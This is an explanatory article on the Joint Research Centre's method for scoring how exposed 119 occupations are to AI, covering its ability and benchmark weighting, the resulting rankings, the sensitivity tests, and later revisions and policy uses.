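# The Joint Research Centre's measure of how exposed occupations are to AI

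## What the JRC researchers set out to measure

An AI exposure score ranks occupations by how closely their work relates to what AI researchers are trying to make machines do. Researchers created the first such scores when employment and productivity statistics showed little trace of AI, because they wanted an earlier sign of where it might change work. The score described here comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, and the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain. It ranks 119 occupation groups, from electrical engineers to cleaners.

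Older software could take over a task only if someone could write down the rules for it. People can't do this for much of their work because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966, we know more than we can tell. Machine learning avoids this problem because the program infers the rules from examples of inputs and correct outputs. *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) starts from this difference. Until then, economists had described tasks by their routine, abstract and manual content, which had worked well for earlier waves of computerisation. The JRC team thought these categories were too coarse for a technology that might affect work that nobody had yet adapted for machines.

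### The team and its papers

Songül Tolan, Annarosa Pesole, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Enrique Fernández-Macías and Emilia Gómez, who worked at the JRC, wrote the 2021 article with José Hernández-Orallo, who worked in Valencia. They came from two fields that had little to do with each other. Fernández-Macías had helped to build a classification of the tasks people do at work, and Hernández-Orallo studied how to test AI systems. His paper *AI Evaluation* (2014) had already set out a way to describe a system by its cognitive abilities instead of the tasks its makers designed it for.

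The collaboration began with a problem of terminology. In July 2018, Fernández-Macías, Gómez and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A multidisciplinary task-based perspective for evaluating the impact of AI autonomy* that labour researchers and computer scientists mean different things by "task". To a labour economist, selling and teaching are tasks. To the organisers of an AI competition, a task consists of a dataset, a problem statement, the correct answers and a scoring method. The researchers complained that defining tasks this way oversimplifies them, even within AI. They called for a common framework onto which both kinds of task could be mapped and suggested that skills or abilities might connect the two, but their paper contained no ranking or data.

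*Does AI Qualify for the Job?* (Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues, 2020), presented in February 2020 at a conference on AI, ethics and society in New York, linked 59 work tasks to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. The researchers meant people to use these links to find which jobs a given area of AI research bears on, or which research would have to grow before AI affected a given job. For general office clerks, that research included work on extracting data from documents and on answering questions. The researchers thought their model was useful for helping people decide where research should go, and did not claim to predict where it would lead.

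Later that year, the same six researchers ranked occupations by an "AI impact score" in *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI*, a JRC working paper (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2020). An article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* followed in June 2021 and sets out the method in full. Some of its wording is more cautious. The "impact score" became an "exposure score", and the benchmarks, which the working paper's abstract had presented as a gauge of progress in AI, became a gauge of "research intensity", meaning how much attention researchers give to a problem. The title kept the word "impact", which overstates what the article shows.

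### Tasks, abilities, benchmarks and exposure

Following the economist David Autor, the team defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, such as writing a letter or lifting a patient. It sorts tasks by whether the worker acts on physical things, information or other people. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, though often a loose one. Fernández-Macías and colleagues noted that regulation, history and convention all shape job titles, and that people who call themselves lawyers may share a field of knowledge more than a set of activities.

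A cognitive ability, such as navigation, is a broad capacity that a person or a machine may need for a task. A courier uses navigation to find a way around a closed street, and a robot uses it to cross a warehouse without hitting the shelves.

A benchmark is a standard test, dataset or competition that researchers use to compare AI systems. One of the best known is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Research groups run their programs on the same pictures and compare how often each program names the right object.

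An occupation's exposure is how strongly its work draws on the abilities that AI research concentrates on. General office clerks are more exposed than waiters because more of a clerk's work consists of reading, writing and looking things up, and much AI research deals with language and search.

### Why abilities and not skills

The method depends on a distinction between abilities and skills that everyday speech hardly makes. Tolan and colleagues treat abilities as innate and primary, and skills as acquired by combining abilities with experience and knowledge in a particular domain. For example, drafting a contract is a skill that combines the ability to understand language with years of legal training.

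The JRC researchers chose abilities over skills because they thought knowledge and experience were not suitable properties of AI, so linking benchmarks to skills would invite measurement error. This is the weaker part of their reasoning. Fernández-Macías and colleagues, five of whom (including Hernández-Orallo) also signed the 2021 article, had already remarked that developers now train many AI services much as people train for a skill. Language models also hold more factual knowledge than any individual. A better, practical reason for preferring abilities is that there are thousands of skills, most of them specific to one line of work, while a short list of abilities can describe a nurse, an accountant and a chess program alike.

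### Where the 14 abilities come from

The JRC team adopted its list of cognitive abilities from *AI Extenders*, a 2019 paper by Hernández-Orallo and Vold about AI tools that work so closely with a person that they become part of how the person thinks. Hernández-Orallo and Vold merged lists from three fields to survey what such tools might extend, and acknowledged that no standard catalogue of cognitive abilities exists.

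The researchers drew their list of cognitive abilities from human psychology, the study of animal cognition and AI. The psychological sources were the psychologist Louis Thurstone's primary mental abilities and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, about ten broad abilities below it and many narrow ones at the bottom. For animal cognition, the researchers used the chapter headings of a standard handbook. For AI, they used the main areas covered by the field's leading journal and two lists of what a generally intelligent machine should be able to do. They then matched synonyms and related terms to reduce the list to a workable number of abilities.

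The researchers chose abilities from the middle level of the hierarchy. They excluded driving a car and musical skill as too specific, and general intelligence and creativity as too general. They left out processing speed because it is not properly an ability, and smell because sight and hearing seemed enough to represent the senses. They also left out personality traits, arguing that a designer can imitate them in a machine by changing its goals.

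The table gives the resulting list, with the three groups into which Tolan and colleagues sort the abilities according to what they deal with.

| Ability | What it covers | Deals with |
|---|---|---|
| Memory processes | Storing new information to recover later | Ideas |
| Sensorimotor interaction | Perceiving and handling objects, real or virtual | Things |
| Visual processing | Recognising objects and symbols in images and video | Things |
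| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, music and other sounds, even in noise | Things |
| Attention and search | Picking out what matters from a stream of information | Ideas |
| Planning, sequential decision-making and acting | Foreseeing consequences and choosing a course of action | Ideas |
| Comprehension and expression | Understanding, summarising and composing texts or stories | Ideas |
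| Communication | Getting a message to the right people in the right way | People |
| Emotion and self-control | Reading others' feelings and managing one's own | People |
| Navigation | Moving oneself or objects safely from place to place | Things |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Generalising from examples, instructions and demonstrations | Ideas |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | Drawing new conclusions from numbers, facts and rules | Ideas |
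| Mind modelling and social interaction | Working out what others believe, want and intend | People |
| Metacognition and confidence assessment | Knowing one's own limits and when to delegate | People |

The definitions are narrower than the names suggest. Memory means forming new memories and excludes short-term memory, because almost every task needs that. Communication concerns whether a message arrives and has its effect, while the message's content falls under comprehension and expression. The team counted a task as needing an ability only if every instance of the task requires it, whether a human or a robot does the work. Reading a manual does not count as needing visual processing because, as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out, a blind person can read one in Braille. As a result, sight counts for much less in this scheme than in most people's working day.

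### Why put abilities in the middle

Linking work tasks directly to AI benchmarks would be simpler, but it works only for some jobs. Progress in machine translation clearly matters to translators. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues ask what research on language processing in general means for a lawyer, and a direct link does not work there. The lists of tasks and benchmarks barely overlap. The tasks include "lifting or moving people" and "advising people", while the benchmarks include ImageNet and a robot football tournament.

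The method links AI research to work tasks through the abilities that both involve. Hardly anyone plays Go for a living, and no task in the work surveys resembles it, so a direct comparison would count all the research on Go as irrelevant to employment. But a program that plays Go well needs memory, learning and planning, as do plenty of jobs. The same is true of chess and poker. An ability can also serve many tasks once a machine has it. For example, a system that understands language can help with reading e-mails, writing them and advising customers. The method can therefore detect exposure in tasks for which nobody has yet built an AI product, which Tolan and colleagues regard as its main advantage. It also shows which abilities make an occupation exposed, whereas a direct link would give only a total.

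The Go argument has a gap, because a program may plan superbly at Go and be unable to plan anything else. Tolan and colleagues acknowledge that most of their benchmarks have narrow goals, and that a highly specialised system is often the easiest way to do well on them. Hernández-Orallo had himself recommended judging specialised systems by their tasks and keeping ability tests for more general ones. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, restates that distinction and finds that real systems do not fit neatly into either category.

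The difficulty doesn't undermine the method, because it measures how much attention a benchmark receives rather than the abilities of any particular program. For Go, the method requires only that people who work on the game are working on a planning problem, and that some of what they learn will carry over to other uses. This claim is more modest, but it is still an assumption. The team says openly that they suppose intense research on a benchmark goes with advances that can soon reach real applications.

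### Abilities that come apart in machines

Job interviews test the abilities that set candidates apart and take for granted those that adults share, such as recognising a colleague or following a conversation. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026), a report that Hernández-Orallo co-wrote, explains that nobody can safely take such abilities for granted in AI systems, because their profiles are "jagged". A system may know more facts than any person and still be unreliable at perceiving and acting in a cluttered, natural scene. Strength in one ability is poor evidence that an AI system has the other abilities that would accompany it in a human.

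The JRC team had anticipated part of this objection. Their main criterion for keeping two abilities separate was whether a natural or artificial system could conceivably master one but fail at the other. If they could imagine no such system, they merged the two. They therefore did not assume, in building the list, that abilities occur together as they do in people.

But the criterion doesn't help with differences within a single entry. "Planning" is one entry on the list, yet a machine might plan a chess attack well and a school timetable badly. A longer list would separate more of these cases but be harder to use, and the researchers describe their list of 14 as a compromise.

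Another problem is that job descriptions tend to leave out what everyone can do. Tolan and colleagues concede that their work data may not fully reflect common-sense abilities, such as moving around and handling objects, following simple orders, and understanding that other people have purposes. Every occupation may need these abilities, so if machines lack them, an occupation can rank high on exposure even though no machine could do the job unaided. Prunty and colleagues use 18 capabilities chosen to cover general workplace activity rather than the specialist skills that distinguish one worker from another. They grade how much of each capability a test question demands on a scale from 0 to 5, whereas the JRC method records only whether a task or benchmark requires an ability.

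### Exposure is not automation

The exposure score measures research effort in AI, so exposure does not imply automation, in which a machine does a task in place of a person. Research effort does not always lead to progress, since some lines of work turn out to be dead ends and breakthroughs do not always come where most people are looking. Even where progress comes, most tasks require several abilities at once, and a machine that supplies one of them may change how a person does the task without taking it over.

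What employers do depends on more than technical feasibility. Tolan and colleagues separated the two in the 2020 working paper, and the 2021 article lists the other factors: the cost of labour relative to the machine, how a firm organises its work, and how much demand grows when a product becomes cheaper. If demand grows enough, a technology that saves labour on each unit can still increase total employment.

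The researchers expect AI to transform occupations far more often than it replaces them in the short and medium term, mainly by helping workers. They cite the economist James Bessen, noting that past technologies followed this pattern. That view may be right, but it is based on economic history and the score doesn't support it, since one occupation could shed staff while another with the same score hires.

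The study also leaves out every technology that does not need AI. Its example is the self-checkout machine, which takes over a supermarket cashier's work with a barcode scanner and ordinary software. It excludes online platforms, general digitalisation and some areas of robotics for the same reason. A score that mixed AI with every other kind of machine could not show what AI in particular contributes. Because of this restriction, an occupation near the bottom of the ranking can still lose jobs to machines that do not use AI.

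## How the exposure score is calculated

An occupation's exposure score is a weighted average of the research intensities of the 14 abilities, with more weight on the abilities that the occupation's tasks use most. The arithmetic is simple, so most possible errors are in the judgements and counts it uses.

### Rating the tasks

Tolan and colleagues first rated 59 tasks in each of 119 occupation groups, taken from the three-digit level of the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-3). No single source covers all the tasks, so they combined three. In the European Working Conditions Survey (EWCS), workers report how much of their time involves tasks such as lifting or moving people. In the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), respondents report how often they do things such as reading letters or e-mails. O*NET, the US database of occupations, gives the level of abilities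 such as oral comprehension that a job requires. The team averaged the survey answers by occupation and rescaled all the ratings from 0 to 1.

A rating of 0.8 can therefore mean most of the working day, several times a week or a high level of proficiency. The sources still agree fairly well. Where several questions measure similar things, Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that reaches 1 when the answers are perfectly consistent, is between 0.8 and 0.9. O*NET is a bigger limitation because it describes American jobs and gives each occupation one value, which hides differences between countries and between workers with the same job title. The researchers cite earlier European work that found that what people in an occupation do varies little between countries.

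Some items on the list of tasks, such as "trunk strength", "written comprehension" and "deductive reasoning", are human abilities rather than units of work that produce output. Linking written comprehension to the ability to comprehend text is also close to circular. In the 2020 working paper, Tolan and colleagues named four kinds of task missing from the list: navigation, planning, searching for information, and making sense of unstructured sights and sounds. A year later they expected the effect of these gaps to be marginal, and noted that little AI research dealt with navigation. That argument doesn't apply to visual processing, which was one of the busiest areas of AI research.

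### Linking tasks to abilities

Researchers from sociology, cognitive psychology, computer science and economics then decided which abilities each task requires. Six of them judged every combination of task and ability, and marked only those in which the ability was absolutely necessary for the task. They followed the Delphi method, in which experts judge independently, discuss the results and judge again. The team kept a combination if at least two of the six had marked it, so that one person's unusual choice would not count.

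For many tasks the answer was easy. All six agreed that writing letters requires comprehension and expression as well as communication, and that calculating prices requires quantitative reasoning. Nobody thought that standing required any of the 14 abilities. Average consensus rose from about 81% in the first round to about 88% in the second. (These figures first appeared in the working paper, where they covered 62 tasks, so they describe a slightly earlier version of the list.)

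For each combination of a task and an ability, consensus is the gap between the share of annotators who marked the link and the share who didn't. It is 100% when all six agree, 33% when they split four to two, and zero when they split evenly. The measure is generous because agreement that a task does not need an ability counts as much as agreement that it does, and most combinations are of the first kind. For example, all six annotators linked carrying heavy loads to sensorimotor interaction and navigation, and two also linked it to attention and search. Consensus for the task as a whole is 95%, even though four of the six did not mark the link to attention and search, which the team kept.

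### From tasks to ability weights

Next, the team multiplied each link by the occupation's rating for the task. If an occupation has a rating of 0.8 for writing letters, both comprehension and communication receive 0.8 from that task.

Adding up these numbers directly would have given too much weight to whatever the surveys ask about most. The list contains "persuasion", "persuading or influencing people", "negotiation", "negotiating with people" and "selling or influencing others", which overlap heavily. The team therefore sorted the 59 tasks into 14 task indices, or groups of similar tasks, and averaged within each group. (That there are also 14 abilities is a coincidence.) For each ability it then added up the averages and divided by the total for all abilities:

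*w(a)* = Σₖ *m(k, a)* ÷ Σₐ Σₖ *m(k, a)*

Here *m(k, a)* is the average for ability *a* within task index *k*, and *w(a)* is the ability's weight in the occupation. Each occupation's weights add up to 1.

Averaging stops duplicate questions from dominating, but it makes the result depend on how the classification divides up work. Tolan and colleagues used a classification with eight indices for intellectual tasks, four for social tasks and only two for physical ones, strength and dexterity. Reading and writing alone have three, for business, technical and humanities texts. A bricklayer's lifting and handling can contribute to only two of the 14 indices, however much of the day they take up. The team took the classification from an established model of work, which is better than inventing one, but another model would have produced different weights.

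The researchers use two occupations to explain the formula's last step, dividing by the total. Visual processing may matter equally to a surgeon and to someone who classifies offensive online content, but the surgeon has to combine it with sensorimotor interaction. If AI research is intense in visual processing and sparse in sensorimotor interaction, it should affect the classifier more. With invented research intensities of 0.20 for visual processing and 0.05 for sensorimotor interaction, a classifier who needs only visual processing scores 0.20, and a surgeon who needs both equally scores 0.125. Without the division, the surgeon would have scored higher than the classifier, because the second ability would have added to the score.

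This division only takes an average, although Tolan and colleagues describe it as an allowance for the extra effort of coordinating several abilities. If both abilities had an intensity of 0.20, the surgeon would also score 0.20, even though a machine would still have to coordinate sight and touch. The division also removes differences in the overall amount of activity, so an occupation rated exactly half as high as another on every task gets the same score.

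### Linking and weighting the benchmarks

A group of AI specialists decided which abilities each of 328 benchmarks requires. They applied the same standard of absolute necessity, but Tolan and colleagues report no consensus figures for this step. Each judgement covers a whole benchmark, even if its questions require different abilities.

If a benchmark requires several abilities, the team divides it among them because it assumes that combining more abilities takes more research effort. Counted this way, the working paper's 328 benchmarks include the equivalent of 73 for attention and search, 71 for comprehension and expression, and 67 for visual processing. Planning has 5, navigation has 2 and metacognition has none. An ability without benchmarks has no research intensity, however much work depends on it. Because an occupation's weights must add up to 1, any weight on metacognition lowers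 the occupation's score.

The team then weighted the benchmarks by the attention they receive. It searched AITopics, an archive of news, blog posts and research papers kept by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, for documents that mention each benchmark. It converted the number of hits in each year into shares that add up to 100%. The research intensity of an ability is then

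*I(a)* = Σ_b *r(a, b)* × *d(b)*

where *r(a, b)* is the part of benchmark *b* that goes to ability *a*, and *d(b)* is the benchmark's share of the hits.

The formula printed in the 2021 article leaves out the document weight, *d(b)*, so anyone who follows it will count an obscure dataset as heavily as ImageNet. Tolan and colleagues repeated the omission in a 2022 summary. It is probably a notation error, because the article's text describes the document weights, its graph of research intensity uses them, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had given the weighted formula in 2020.

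### Why the team counted activity

The researchers decided against measuring how quickly AI systems improve on the benchmarks, mainly because the results have no common scale. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues write that combining a video-game score with the result of a translation test is meaningless. Even a single benchmark can have several measures. The team's example is COCO, a collection of pictures for object recognition, which has three. Progress also tends to come in jumps, and it can be hard to tell whether it came from better methods or simply from more data and faster computers. Document counts avoid these problems because mentions can be counted the same way in any field.

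The drawback is that the score measures research effort, which does not always bring progress. Tolan and colleagues add that researchers pay less attention to problems that are already solved or still far too hard. An ability could therefore lose research intensity because machines had mastered it. But solved problems can also gain attention. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that programs had long been able to read almost perfectly, gained attention over the decade to 2018, probably because it had become a convenient first test for new methods.

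The yearly figures are shares, so they also cannot show the growth of AI research as a whole. The share for planning fell slightly between 2008 and 2018, even though the amount of research on it grew. Researchers still use attention as a measure. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) builds one index from scientific and public attention to AI and another from progress in benchmark results.

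### A worked example

To get the score, the team multiplied each ability's weight in an occupation by its research intensity and added up the products:

*score* = Σₐ *w(a)* × *I(a)*

In this example, an office job and a manual job each consist of three tasks: writing letters, calculating prices and carrying heavy loads. Each task forms its own task index. The example uses the annotators' links between tasks and abilities, but all the other numbers are invented. The office job has ratings of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 for the three tasks, and the manual job has 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9.

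In the office job, comprehension and communication each receive 0.8 from writing letters, and quantitative reasoning receives 0.5 from calculating prices. The three abilities linked to carrying loads receive 0.1 each. The total is 2.4, so comprehension has a weight of 0.8 ÷ 2.4, or 0.333. The total for the manual job is 3.0.

| Ability | Research intensity | Weight in office job | Weight in manual job |
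|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and expression | 0.15 | 0.333 | 0.033 |
| Communication | 0.05 | 0.333 | 0.033 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 0.12 | 0.208 | 0.033 |
| Sensorimotor interaction | 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.300 |
| Attention and search | 0.20 | 0.042 | 0.300 |
| Navigation | 0.01 | 0.042 | 0.300 |
| **Score** | | **0.1025** | **0.0887** |

The two scores are surprisingly close because of the disputed link. Attention and search contributes 0.06 to the manual job's score, about two thirds of the total, only because two of the six annotators thought that carrying loads requires it. If the team had required three votes, the office job's score would hardly change, at 0.098, but the manual job's would fall by more than half, to 0.041. Any single link has less effect in a real occupation, which has many more tasks. The team also tested how much changes in the annotation would alter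 the real ranking.

For the published ranking, the researchers used research intensities from 2018 and converted the scores into percentiles. With 119 occupations, each step up the ranking raises the percentile by about 0.008. Percentiles are easy to read, but a large gap between them can correspond to a small difference in score. The working paper gives the scores before conversion, and the lowest is 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, so all the occupations lie in the top quarter of the scale.

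### What the document counts pick up

The 2021 article lists all 328 benchmarks with their average intensities, which add up to 1. Ten benchmarks account for 59% of the total, and about fifty have an intensity of zero. Go has the highest intensity, 0.17, six times that of ImageNet.

Go is also one of the commonest verbs in English. DRIVE and RACE, two other benchmarks with high counts, are ordinary words too. Tolan and colleagues don't describe any step that would separate the benchmarks from these other meanings, so the search may have counted many documents that have nothing to do with them. This is an inference, but comparisons within the list support it:

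- DRIVE is a set of retinal photographs for testing programs that trace blood vessels. Its intensity is 0.05, about 130 times that of STARE, a similar set that researchers often use alongside it.
- RACE consists of reading questions from English exams in Chinese schools. Its intensity is 26 times that of SQuAD, a better-known reading test.
- The trend line for Go slopes slightly downwards from 2008 to 2018, although the program AlphaGo made the game a major subject of AI news in 2016.

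Other names can appear in papers that don't use the benchmark. Netflix is a company as well as a dataset of film ratings, and a paper can mention Wikipedia without testing anything on it. The search may also have missed papers on PLANNINGCOMP, RLCOMP and DARPAGC, which all have an intensity of zero. DARPAGC is presumably the DARPA Grand Challenge, a competition for driverless cars, and few writers would use the code. If the team searched for the names as they appear in the list, it will have undercounted some research on planning and navigation.

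Because of such errors, one ambiguous word could account for most of an ability's research intensity. If the specialists linked Go to memory, learning and planning, then planning receives a third of Go's intensity, or nearly 0.06. If all 328 benchmarks counted equally, planning would receive less than 0.02 from the whole list. The errors affect several abilities at once, so their effect on the ranking is hard to guess without repeating the calculation.

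The team checked its counts against Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term. Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.43 between the two sources. More than 80% of the benchmarks had search interest at or near zero, and ρ rose to 0.68 when the team left out those at zero. The researchers took this as support for their method. The result suggests that the archive captures something about the popularity of the better-known benchmarks, but it doesn't rule out the problem with names. People who type "go" or "race" into Google are rarely looking for an AI benchmark either, and an error common to both sources would raise the correlation.

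### Repeating the calculation

The researchers published their data and code on GitHub (nandomp/AIlabour), and the article includes the full lists of tasks and benchmarks. Papers With Code, a website that collected machine-learning results, was one of their main sources of benchmarks, but it plays no part in the weighting, so someone who keeps the original 328 benchmarks doesn't need it. Updating the weights requires a new document count, from AITopics or another archive. Counting citations of the paper that introduced each benchmark would avoid most of the trouble with ordinary words, but it would leave out news and blog posts.

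Casas, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2026), a team that includes three of the original researchers, updated the method in *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era*. They kept the 14 abilities and the weighting by research intensity, which they measured in the AI literature from 2008 to 2024. They expanded the benchmarks only from 328 to 352, but nearly doubled the number of tasks to 108 and increased the occupations to 127.

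## Which occupations are most exposed, and how firm the ranking is

Electrotechnology engineers come first in the 2021 ranking and street vendors come last. Tolan and colleagues used research intensities from 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared, so the results reflect AI research at that time. The table gives exposure percentiles for seven of the 119 occupations.

| Occupation | Exposure percentile |
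|---|---|
| Electrotechnology engineers | 1.000 |
| Software and applications developers and analysts | 0.983 |
| Secondary education teachers | 0.882 |
| General office clerks | 0.798 |
| Medical doctors | 0.714 |
| Heavy truck and bus drivers | 0.227 |
| Domestic, hotel and office cleaners and helpers | 0.034 |

The ten most exposed occupations are in engineering, computing, mathematics, finance and laboratory science. The ten least exposed include cleaners, waiters, cashiers, hairdressers and farm labourers. The researchers thought readers might be surprised that doctors, teachers and engineers rank high, since earlier waves of automation had affected these occupations less.

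Some other results are stranger. Farmers who raise both crops and animals (0.866) rank above office clerks, lawyers and doctors. Nursing professionals (0.244) rank well below nursing associates (0.462), who are less qualified. Hotel and restaurant managers (0.118) rank just above street and market salespersons.

### Why most exposure came through ideas

An ability adds much to exposure only if many jobs use it and many AI researchers work on it. In 2018, the abilities that attracted intense research and mattered in most occupations were mainly those that deal with ideas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, conceptualisation, and quantitative reasoning.

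Visual processing, which deals with things, was also among the most researched abilities, but it had little weight in most occupations. This is partly because the annotators often marked sensorimotor interaction where they could have marked visual or auditory processing. Among the abilities that deal with people, communication and metacognition matter in most jobs, but the team found almost no research on metacognition or social interaction. It suggested that this is because suitable benchmarks are lacking and because it is difficult to build machines that can work with others who have their own beliefs and intentions.

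The ideas group has six abilities and the other two groups have four each, but that doesn't explain its lead. Even planning, which usually contributed least of the six, often contributed more than communication, the strongest of the people abilities.

Attention and search has a high weight in every occupation, which raises all the scores but does little to separate them. The weights vary most for quantitative reasoning and sensorimotor interaction, so an occupation's rank depends heavily on how much of its work is reasoning with numbers and how much is handling objects. Waiters and shop salespersons rank low partly because much of their weight falls on abilities used in dealing with people. Because the weights are relative, self-control can have a higher weight for a shop salesperson than for a teacher even if the salesperson doesn't need more of it. Teaching also demands so much comprehension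 and communication that self-control makes up a smaller share of the total.

### How far the ranking depends on the annotators

The team tested the ranking by changing the annotators' votes on which abilities each task requires. For each ability, it lowered the vote counts by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the counts vary from task to task), which left fewer links between tasks and abilities, then raised them by the same amount, which gave more.

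| Occupation | Published | Fewer links | More links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrotechnology engineers | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.941 |
| General office clerks | 0.798 | 0.857 | 0.664 |
| Locomotive engine drivers and related workers | 0.723 | 0.966 | 0.252 |
| Medical doctors | 0.714 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| Metal processing and finishing plant operators | 0.622 | 0.765 | 0.118 |
| Retail and wholesale trade managers | 0.370 | 0.193 | 0.857 |
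| Hotel and restaurant managers | 0.118 | 0.084 | 0.622 |
| Domestic, hotel and office cleaners and helpers | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.084 |

Engineers, doctors and cleaners keep nearly the same rank whether the measure uses fewer links or more. Locomotive drivers move the most, from fifth place with fewer links to 90th with more, while hotel and restaurant managers rise from 110th to 46th. Of the 119 occupations, 79 stay within a quarter of the scale, but 23 move so far that the researchers gave them no stars for certainty.

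Comparing the whole rankings using the article's percentiles gives a Spearman's ρ of 0.93 between the published ranking and the one with fewer links, and 0.76 between the published ranking and the one with more links. The two altered rankings are less similar to each other, with a ρ of 0.57.

The 23 unstable occupations include nine of the ten groups of managers and senior officials, and all nine rise in the ranking when there are more links. Another nine are machine operators, metal and wood workers, assemblers and locomotive drivers, and all of these fall. The votes on "resolving conflicts and negotiating", a typical management task, may explain this pattern. All six annotators linked the task to communication, emotion and self-control, and mind modelling, on which there was little research. Only one annotator linked it to attention and search, and only one to conceptualisation. If a looser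 rule includes links with so few votes, managers gain weight on heavily researched abilities and overtake other occupations.

Tolan and colleagues examined the ability weights of nine occupations, found equally wide margins of uncertainty, and wrote that uncertainty in the annotations should have a limited effect on the ranking. But those nine vary less than most occupations. Eight stay within a quarter of the scale, and only shop salespersons vary more, from 0.092 to 0.462. Their statement does not hold for managers and machine operators in the article's table.

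The test is severe in one respect, because it shifts the votes on every task in the same direction, while real disagreements would partly cancel out. But it is incomplete, because the team did not vary the links between benchmarks and abilities, the document counts or the grouping of tasks, all of which could also change where occupations rank. A manager's place in the ranking means very little, but the contrast between engineers and cleaners is large enough to remain despite a good deal of error.

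### Teachers and the Commission's 90%

The Commission has used the score to tell policymakers which occupations AI will affect. In a June 2025 JRC policy brief on the method, *Anticipating the impact of AI on occupations*, Dessart, Fernandez Macias and Gomez Gutierrez (2025) list engineers, teachers and administration professionals (a group that includes policymakers) among the occupations on which AI has the largest impact. They list cleaners and construction labourers among those on which it has much less. These examples fit the 2021 ranking, but the brief's summary uses the word "impact" throughout, which the 2021 article had dropped from the name of the score.

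The European Commission's *How is generative AI impacting our economy, society and policy?*, a web page presenting the Joint Research Centre's *Generative AI Outlook Report* (2025), states that teaching is more exposed to AI than 90% of other occupations. The Commission attributes this figure to a JRC study without naming it. The 2025 brief is the most likely source, since it singles out teachers, and the website Pulse-Z also described secondary school teachers as near the top of the JRC's new index.

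If the brief used the 2021 ranking, the figure is true of only some teachers:

| Teaching occupation | Exposure percentile | Share of other occupations ranked lower |
|---|---|---|
| University and higher education | 0.899 | 90% |
| Secondary education | 0.882 | 88% |
| Vocational education | 0.765 | 76% |
| Primary school and early childhood | 0.706 | 70% |
| Other teaching professionals | 0.597 | 59% |

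The Commission offers the figure as an example of the effects of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. A ranking that uses research intensities from 2018 can't support that. Generative AI may still affect teachers more than most workers, but showing this would require later data.

### The 2026 revision

In *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (March 2026), Casas and colleagues tracked exposure in the European labour market from 2008 to 2024. They report that exposure rose exponentially in all occupational categories. Highly skilled occupations remain more exposed than elementary ones, such as cleaning and labouring.

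The recent surge in AI research has mostly affected abilities that deal with ideas, including attention and search, comprehension and expression, and logical reasoning. According to Casas and colleagues, this has raised exposure in almost every occupation because almost every job involves processing information and solving problems, which require these abilities.

The 2018 figures aged quickly, as the result for comprehension and expression shows. In the 2021 article, this ability's share of AI research had declined slightly over the previous decade, so extending the trend would not have predicted the rise of large language models.

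The exponential rise is harder to interpret because the 2021 method used yearly shares that add up to 100%. Exposure could still rise in every category for a while if research moved from visual processing, which few jobs use much, to comprehension, which most do. But exponential growth in every category would be unlikely. The revision therefore probably lets research intensity grow with the volume of AI research, for instance by counting documents instead of using their shares.

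If so, much of the rise reflects growth in the AI literature itself, and a doubling of papers doesn't mean that AI has become twice as useful in an office. Casas and colleagues conclude that their findings point to a substantial impact across the labour market, but their evidence shows only that the rise was broad.

El Español's *Los empleos y habilidades más expuestos al impacto de la IA* (September 2026) ranked doctors, technicians and managers as the most exposed occupations. It also reported that JRC researchers expect tasks that require physical effort or emotional connection to be less affected. That expectation dates from the 2021 article, and there is now some evidence against part of it.

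### Persuasion

Tolan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, in the near future, AI was unlikely to affect abilities for dealing with people. Their list of 59 tasks includes "persuasion" and "persuading or influencing people", so later research on persuasion can partly test this prediction.

Researchers have since found that language models can match or exceed people at written persuasion, even when the people are paid for succeeding. Salespeople and negotiators do more than persuade in writing, but the 2021 expectation covered written persuasion too.

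The JRC method allows two explanations of the result. Machines may have acquired some of the abilities that the annotators thought necessary for influencing people, such as working out what someone else believes and wants. Or they may persuade by other means, such as producing many relevant arguments quickly, in which case persuasion needs fewer people abilities than the annotators supposed. Either explanation counts against the 2021 expectation, because AI can now do work that the method had treated as largely out of its reach.

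The ranking may understate the exposure of some sales jobs. "Other sales workers", a group that includes door-to-door and call-centre sellers, score 0.151, although persuading customers is a large part of their work. The method was likely to miss language models' growing ability to persuade, because few benchmarks tested social interaction and developers didn't need such benchmarks to build persuasive models. The revision could have the same problem, since it kept the approach and added few benchmarks.

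The finding concerns persuading strangers in writing, so it leaves the 2021 expectation untested for tasks such as calming a frightened patient or keeping order in a classroom, where physical presence and a long relationship may matter.

### Wages and inequality

Tolan and colleagues compared occupations' exposure percentiles with 2014 average wages in 12 EU countries and found that better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. They saw no clear pattern among middle-paid occupations, since office clerks rank high in exposure and fishery workers low.

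This differs from what many economists believe happened when computers spread. On that account, computers took over middle-paid work, such as routine clerical jobs, and pushed workers into either better- or worse-paid occupations. The researchers did not expect AI to polarise the labour market in the same way. What they did expect depends on whether AI replaces workers or assists them:

- If AI replaces workers, it will mostly take over the work of people who earn more, and income inequality could fall.
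- If AI assists workers, those who already earn more will gain most in productivity, and inequality could grow.

The exposure score doesn't show which of these opposite outcomes will occur. The researchers thought assistance more likely, and they argued that workers with both analytical and social skills could gain. If AI makes analytical work cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and employers will then need more people to provide it. If that work also requires social skills that machines lack, workers with both kinds of skill can command higher wages. The economist David Deming had found that social and analytical skills complement each other in this way.

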